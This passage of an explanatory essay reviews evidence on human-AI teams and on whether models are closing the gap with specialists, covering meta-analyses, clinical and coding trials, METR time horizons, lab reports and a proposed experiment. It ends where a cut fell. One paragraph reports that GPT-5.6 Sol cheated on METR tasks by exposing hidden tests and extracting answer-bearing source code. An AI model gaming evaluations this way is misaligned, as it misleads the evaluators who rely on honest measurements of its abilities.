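Suppose a tax adviser working alone gets 80% of returns right, a model alone gets 92%, and the two together get 88%. The adviser does better with the model's help, but the pair still gets fewer returns right than the model alone. If the firm requires 90%, the model can meet the standard without her. If the firm requires 95%, the model needs help, but pairing it with this adviser in this way lowers its accuracy.

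In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for a combination that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The adviser's 88% counts as augmentation but not synergy. A firm might still keep her in charge for legal or safety reasons, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

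### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, not language models. Because the experiments had different scoring systems, the researchers converted each difference to a common scale:

*g* = (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

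The effect size, *g*, includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI, which produces text or images. They found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

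| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include the AI alone |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two is stronger would do alone. This gap looks larger in the update, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so it may not have grown.

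Both analyses set a demanding baseline by comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the model scored higher. If the two are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. But an employer has to choose between them before seeing the results. Another weakness of the update is that AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

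The averages also cover tasks with very different outcomes. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and the combination did worse on these (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results the true effect could be zero. Writing a legal memo is more like these creative tasks, so the overall negative effect may not apply to it.

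In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

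### Accepting wrong answers and overruling right ones

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the supervisor overrules a share *u* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is:

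accuracy together = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

This exceeds the model's own accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the mistaken overrulings:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *u*

A supervisor who overrules just 5% of the right answers would need to correct the following share of the wrong ones to break even.

| Model's accuracy alone | Wrong answers the supervisor must correct |
|---|---|
| 73% | 14% |
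| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

As a model improves, its supervisor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. A supervisor who improved last year's model's results could therefore make this year's results worse, even while working the same way.

The formula weights every error equally, but a pharmacist who catches one fatal dose does more good than several needless changes of brand do harm. A supervisor who doubts an answer can also look it up before overruling it, which takes time but lowers *u*.

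### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing who had used GPT-4.

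The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Physicians with access to the same model scored 16 points lower than the model alone. They may have written poor requests, settled on a diagnosis too early or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

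The model-only result also involved human guidance. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and pasted in each case in full, while the physicians wrote their own requests. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the researchers' skill at writing prompts. The model-only figure is imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases.

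The same group's other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), had a different result. It tested 92 physicians on five cases with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lump found by chance on a lung scan. Physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The 41% that Wei Xing cited for physicians with GPT-4 matches this trial's median.

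Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may have helped them. The rubric also gave credit for right answers without deducting marks for wrong ones, which favours the long answers that language models tend to write. The difference in scores could be anywhere from 9 points in favour of GPT-4 alone to 7 points in favour of physicians with GPT-4, so the trial can't show whether the physicians added anything.

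GPT-4 is several generations old. In the *Science* study of clinical reasoning, o1-preview alone far outscored physicians using GPT-4, but that comparison doesn't show how well physicians would score using o1-preview.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a more recent trial, which measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to have a language model inside the medical records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

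The researchers conclude that the model was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. Failure was so rare that even a 23% reduction would prevent it in only about one patient in 200. A much better diagnosis on paper may also make little difference for patients who would have recovered anyway.

### Where members of the public lost information

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots work for untrained people, who may not be able to describe a case in medical terms as physicians can. The 1,298 participants were British adults. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group could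 use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search.

Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using the models.

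The transcripts show that this information was lost at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases, 26 percentage points lower than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

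Users had trouble recognising the right suggestion. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The users' final lists were 39% relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Users were rejecting right answers as well as accepting wrong ones. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a poor guide when a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

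The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The models alone chose the right response in only 56.3% of cases, so even a user who followed their advice perfectly would often have chosen wrongly.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. The chatbots did better with these than with real people, and the simulated results were only weakly related to the real ones. Pu and colleagues' tests with simulated users may therefore also be too optimistic. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the loss at the first point, but users would still have to recognise the right answer.

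### Teams that checked social-science papers

Abel Brodeur, David Valenta and colleagues studied graduate-level work in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). (Abel Brodeur is not the Peter Brodeur who tested o1 on emergency-room records.) At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, to 103 teams that checked published papers.

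Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the original code, look for coding errors, and propose two further tests of the paper's conclusions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
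|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. The AI-assisted teams were also no faster at reproducing the results, although their members later told the researchers that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

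The cause is unclear. An obvious explanation is over-reliance, since a team that asks ChatGPT to look for errors may read the code less carefully itself. If this were the only cause, the teams that used ChatGPT most should have found the fewest errors, but they found slightly more than the teams that used it least. That comparison involves few teams, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

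Members of the AI-led teams still wrote the requests, so these teams were not a true model-only group, although the rules stopped members from applying their own knowledge of the paper. The teams were also at a disadvantage because ChatGPT ran Python while the participants worked in Stata or R. The result shows how much the researchers' own reading contributed when the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A current agent can run the original code directly and would almost certainly reproduce more than 37% of the results. It is less clear whether it would also find the major errors, because it would have to notice that the code does something different from what the paper describes.

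### Software developers with and without AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of whether specialists, in this case experienced programmers, benefit from models on familiar work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

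The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. Before they started, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers knew their projects extremely well and had much context that the model lacked, so the slowdown may not apply to someone working on unfamiliar code. The trial also had no model-only group, so it doesn't show that the developers improved on the model.

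METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly differs from no effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made their hours hard to count.

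Other estimates are much higher but less trustworthy. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates, from records of seven METR staff members' work, that the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. It treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because people do tasks with AI that they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

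### Who is able to guide a model

A supervisor can be worse than the model at the task and still improve the result, although the 2024 meta-analysis might suggest otherwise. The supervisor need only notice errors that the model misses, without spoiling too much of its good work. A tax adviser who is worse at calculation than the model may still know that a client has moved abroad. Checking a simplified equation, as in Shih's project, takes only arithmetic, but finding the wrong formula in Schwartz's paper took a specialist.

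A supervisor who is weaker overall than the model can also help by taking on a separate part of the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that a person who supplies the client's facts and leaves the calculation to the model has fewer chances to overrule a right answer.

Seniority made little visible difference to how much GPT-4 helped physicians in the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues. Residents gained an estimated 3 points and fully qualified physicians 0.5, but both groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

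People with less training have had very different results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, typically in their eighth semester. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of students with the model were right, and none of those without it were.

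Novices gained much less from language models in laboratory work. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks using either mid-2025 language models or only the internet. About 5% of those with the models completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of those without, but the difference was not significant.

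The students may have gained more than Bean and colleagues' participants because they knew which symptoms to report and could recognise a plausible diagnosis. This fits Anthropic's coding sessions, where most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. But the trials used different models and cases, so training may not be the only reason. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which written advice can't fully replace.

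None of this shows that a novice can improve a model's work. The students did much better with a model than without one, but the model alone might have scored above 77.5%. To find out who can guide a current model, researchers would need to give the same model to novices, master's graduates and senior specialists, and compare each group with the model alone. Abel Brodeur's study included master's students, but on teams with more senior researchers.

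How well a master's-level specialist can supervise a model probably depends on whether she has something to check its work against. A junior economist can confirm that a model has reproduced a paper's results by comparing its numbers with the published ones. If the model also produces an argument that the paper should have left out a variable, she has to judge that argument herself, and she may accept a wrong one if the model is better at statistics than she is.

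## How to tell whether the gap is closing

A specialist who improves a model's work this year may have nothing to add next year, or may still have to brief the model and check every page. To find out which is happening, an employer would have to track two gaps between models and specialists over time, and most published trends cover only one.

### Two ways to define the gap

The quality gap is how much better a specialist's work is than a model's when both get the same guidance. The guidance gap is how much more of an expert's time the model needs before its work meets the standard expected of a specialist.

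Suppose a law firm scores memos out of 100 and sends out those that score at least 75. A partner spends different amounts of time on a junior lawyer and on a model.

| Partner's time per memo | Junior lawyer's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 75 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 81 | 75 |
| 90 minutes | 85 | 85 |

The junior lawyer and the model write equally good memos when each gets 90 minutes of the partner's time, so a test with that much help would find no gap in quality. But the junior lawyer needs only 20 minutes of the partner's time to reach a score of 75, while the model needs 60, so the partner still has to spend 40 more minutes on each of the model's memos to reach that score.

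If models and specialists scored equally at every level of guidance, both gaps would be closed. Most benchmarks test only one level, usually a complete brief with no help afterwards, so a model can match specialists on these benchmarks while the guidance gap remains.

The guidance gap can also stay open as quality rises because checking the work takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code.

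### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and publishes new results in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. The method has four steps:

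1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts every task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts for the original version.
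3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes every doubling count equally, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)ᵇ)

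Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, so they are probably somewhat more skilled than a new master's graduate, but they know nothing about the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

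The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can keep working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview this way, saying the model could work for at least 16 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Short jobs also don't add up to a long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, while debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault, is a long one.

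The agent and the professionals both get a self-contained task and no help afterwards, so a rising horizon is evidence about the quality gap only at that level of guidance. It doesn't show how much of the briefing the agent needed.

### Working through Claude Opus 4.5's figures

Claude Opus 4.5, the model Schwartz supervised, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve. The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

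*p* / (1 − *p*) = (289 / *t*)ᵇ

At 27 minutes the chance of success is 80%, so the odds are 4:

(289 / 27)ᵇ = 4, so *b* = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

For a two-hour task, the odds of success are (289 / 120)^0.585 ≈ 1.67, so the probability is 1.67 / 2.67, or about 63%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Task length for a person | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
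| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Success rates change slowly with task length. To raise Opus 4.5's from 50% to 80%, an employer would have to give it tasks about eleven times shorter. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which mainly shows that the curve is unreliable so far from the data. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

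The 63% is an average over two-hour tasks, not the chance of success on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also imprecise. Zero Shot Press's *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

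Comparing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 shows why the choice between the 50% and 80% horizons matters. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.5 came out three months later with more than twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so somebody who needed dependable results would hardly have noticed the difference. The two horizons have followed similar trends over the whole series, so this pair of models may be an exception.

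### The trend from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but some changed a lot. GPT-5's rose 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model itself hadn't changed.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
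| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | November 2026 |

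The first four values come from January. In March, METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the January suite. Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the agent often fails, and the suite had few of those left for the best agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a minimum, and a better model could have scored about the same.

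Cheating made the next measurement even harder. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another the model extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, so counting them as failures may be too harsh.

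METR published a harder suite on November 20, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

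METR's estimates of how fast the horizon doubles vary considerably.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 suite, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

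The annual growth factor is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. On the January suite, changing only the starting year moves this factor from 3.6 to 17. The 89-day doubling time is based on the fewest models, so it is the least certain of the three. The November figure, which Faisal also reports, indicates slower growth than the 89-day figure but faster growth than the long-run trend. Progress on these tasks has clearly sped up since 2023, but the size of the speedup is uncertain.

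### What the laboratories report about guidance

Figures on how much guidance models need are much scarcer. The main data series come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both cover the companies' own researchers, who are unusually skilled at using models.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The percentage doesn't measure how long the supervision took. It could rise because Claude needs less help, or because staff choose to let it lead more projects.

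Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of help from the models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment also concerns the speed of research, which could double even if each project needed as much supervision as before.

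OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in the latest six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

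That is a single figure for six months, so it shows the need for steering but not whether the need is falling.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November that tracks how often agents succeed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is the closest thing to public data on how the guidance gap is changing, because a task counts only if the agent completed it alone. The average hides large differences between types of task. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, and 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run finished models.

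Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of software tasks in both months. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of all tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. But OpenAI also said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks than before, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

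Researchers also divide their attention among more agents. By October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, so the average agent must get much less attention. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that the newest model is worth more to them than a good human assistant, but it doesn't show which would take more of their time.

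People can spend less attention on each agent without doing less work per usable result. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's data

The technology writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced by the rapid trends. In September he read OpenAI's chart of success rates on real research tasks from January to July as flat, although OpenAI described the rates as generally rising. In a November essay he conceded some growth, but found it far slower than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

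In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for the tasks OpenAI's researchers give their agents, and about nine minutes for Google's. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates converted from a general capability index to METR's horizon are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

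Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are still three to four times too long, which supports his main point that agents do less well on the work researchers actually give them than METR's original tasks would suggest. OpenAI acknowledges this too.

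His claim of slow growth seems to conflict with OpenAI's November figures, in which success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled. A rough calculation shows how both can be right. If every task in a band has the length at the middle of that band on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

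The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. These numbers are uncertain because they are based on two points per month and extend the curve well below two hours, but the pattern is the same as between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents now sometimes complete long tasks they used to fail, but they are still about as likely to fail short ones.

The 80% horizon matters more for judging how much guidance a model needs, because a researcher can stop checking every result only when failures are rare or easy to spot. Even an 80% success rate is too low for that in most jobs.

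### The argument that the gap is closing

The case for a closing gap depends on four premises:

1. Models' scores on professional tasks are rising.
2. Those tasks represent the job.
3. Experts spend less time on each result they accept.
4. The improvement doesn't come from contamination, better harnesses or easier tasks.

Few people dispute that scores are rising. GDPval's win-or-tie rate, the best pass rate on Agents' Last Exam and METR's time horizon have all gone up. A forum essay, *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, objects that the trend depends on which tasks researchers choose, and that models haven't improved steadily on the tasks they find hard. Its example is ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which a chart of GPT models' scores would have been mostly flat.

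Later results have weakened that example. The successor, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar environments. The best score was about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the benchmark's standard harness. Flat scores on a hard benchmark may only mean that models aren't yet good enough for their scores to rise. But the essay is right that the choice of tasks matters, and researchers still tend to choose tasks that a program can grade.

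The claim that the tasks represent the job is harder to defend. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

Some tasks in the November suite depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results. It works well for code and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take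 months to recognise.

Several findings still support a link between the tasks and the job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons differed greatly in length but also grew exponentially. Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess user conversations from November 2025, and success was lower on tasks that would take a human longer, much as in METR's tests. Models are also improving at the judgement tasks. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models are therefore probably improving at real jobs too, but their level and rate of improvement may differ from those in the tests.

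The claim that experts spend less time on each accepted result has the least evidence. No laboratory publishes figures over time for the minutes experts spend per accepted deliverable. The best substitute is OpenAI's rates of unaided success, which allow a rough estimate. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, she needs half an hour to specify it and an hour to check the result, and she does the work herself if the agent fails. At March's 13% success rate for tasks of this length, delegating takes her 1.5 + 0.87 × 6 = 6.7 hours on average, more than doing the task herself. At October's 35%, it takes 1.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 5.4 hours.

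On those assumptions, the agents went from wasting her time to saving about a tenth of it. The saving would disappear if checking took an hour and 40 minutes instead of one hour. Since OpenAI doesn't report checking time, its data can't establish that guidance per accepted result is falling, though they make it plausible for the company's own researchers. Whether it is falling at a law firm or a hospital is unknown.

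Contamination is unlikely to explain METR's trend, because METR keeps many of its tasks private. Harnesses are a bigger concern. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, on the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that relied on OpenAI's own features. METR picks a suitable harness for each model, so some of the growth in the time horizons it reports may come from better harnesses.

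Whether an improvement comes from the model or its harness may not matter to an employer who buys them together, as long as the harness works for every task without further effort. If an engineer has to adapt it to each new job, those hours are guidance and belong in the total.

METR reran older models when it changed its task suite in January, so its trend compares models on the same tasks. OpenAI's researchers give their agents different work every month, and nobody can rerun March's model on October's requests, so a change in how much guidance the agents need may partly reflect a change in task difficulty. The evidence that quality is catching up on well-specified computer work is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence on guidance could still change with better measurement.

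### A test that would decide it

An experiment could measure both gaps at once if it compared models with master's graduates and varied the amount of help at random.

The test should use tasks that employers in several fields completed after the newest model's training ended. The employers would keep these tasks private until the test was over. The participants would have a master's degree in the field as their highest qualification and one to three years of experience. They would get the same briefing and files as the model, and could use their usual software but no language model.

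Experienced professionals would act as supervisors. For each task, a random draw would determine whether the supervisor worked with a person or the model, and whether she could spend 0, 15, 60 or 120 minutes on guiding and checking the work. Random assignment is essential because supervisors who choose how much help to give will give the most where the work is going badly, which would make heavy guidance appear to cause poor results.

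Supervisors would communicate only in writing, and the model's replies could arrive with a delay, to make it harder to guess whether they came from a model or a person. The model would do each task several times, and at least two people would do it, to show how much results vary between the model's attempts and between people.

Other specialists would then grade the deliverables without knowing who or what had produced each one, or with how much help. They would score each deliverable against a rubric and say whether they would accept it for use. The organisers could insert a few deliverables with known serious errors to find out how many of those errors the graders miss.

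The results would form two curves on a chart of quality (vertical axis) against expert minutes (horizontal axis). The quality gap is the vertical distance between the curves for a given number of expert minutes. The guidance gap is the horizontal distance between them at the acceptance standard.

To show whether the gaps are closing, the organisers would have to repeat the test each year with new tasks and new participants, and also run the previous year's model on the new tasks. If the guidance gap were 40 minutes for the old model and 15 for the new one on the same tasks, the difference could not come from easier tasks. Running the new model in both the old and the new harness (the software around the model) would show how much of the gain came from the harness.

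The study would take considerable but not prohibitive work. It would need about 90 deliverables per group to distinguish reliably between acceptance rates of 50% and 70%. Testing people and one model at four levels of help each would make eight groups, or 720 deliverables. If a task takes a person seven hours and grading takes as long as it did for GDPval, the participants would need about 2,500 hours, the graders 1,300 and the supervisors at most 600. A second model would add grading and supervision but no more participant hours.

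People learn an employer's habits over months, an advantage that single tasks would not measure. To measure it, some participants could do ten tasks in a row for the same client, while the model kept notes from one task to the next. If the graduates needed less of the supervisor's time by the tenth task but the model did not, the model would need more guidance as a colleague than its result on any single task suggested.

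## Projections for 2027 to 2030

Nobody has run a test like that, so projections for the next few years extend trends in narrower data or rely on forecasters' judgement. Some projections are too vague to check. If somebody predicts that by 2028 AI will "do a month's work by itself", people could still disagree in 2028 about whether it had happened.

A forecaster has to specify the task, the success rate, the guidance allowed and the date. For example, a forecaster might predict that by December 2028 a model will complete 80% of the merger analyses that take a junior economist a month, with at most two hours of a senior colleague's time on each. Lowering the success rate to 50%, or raising the limit on the colleague's time to twenty hours, could make the predicted date years earlier.

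### From 12 hours to a working month

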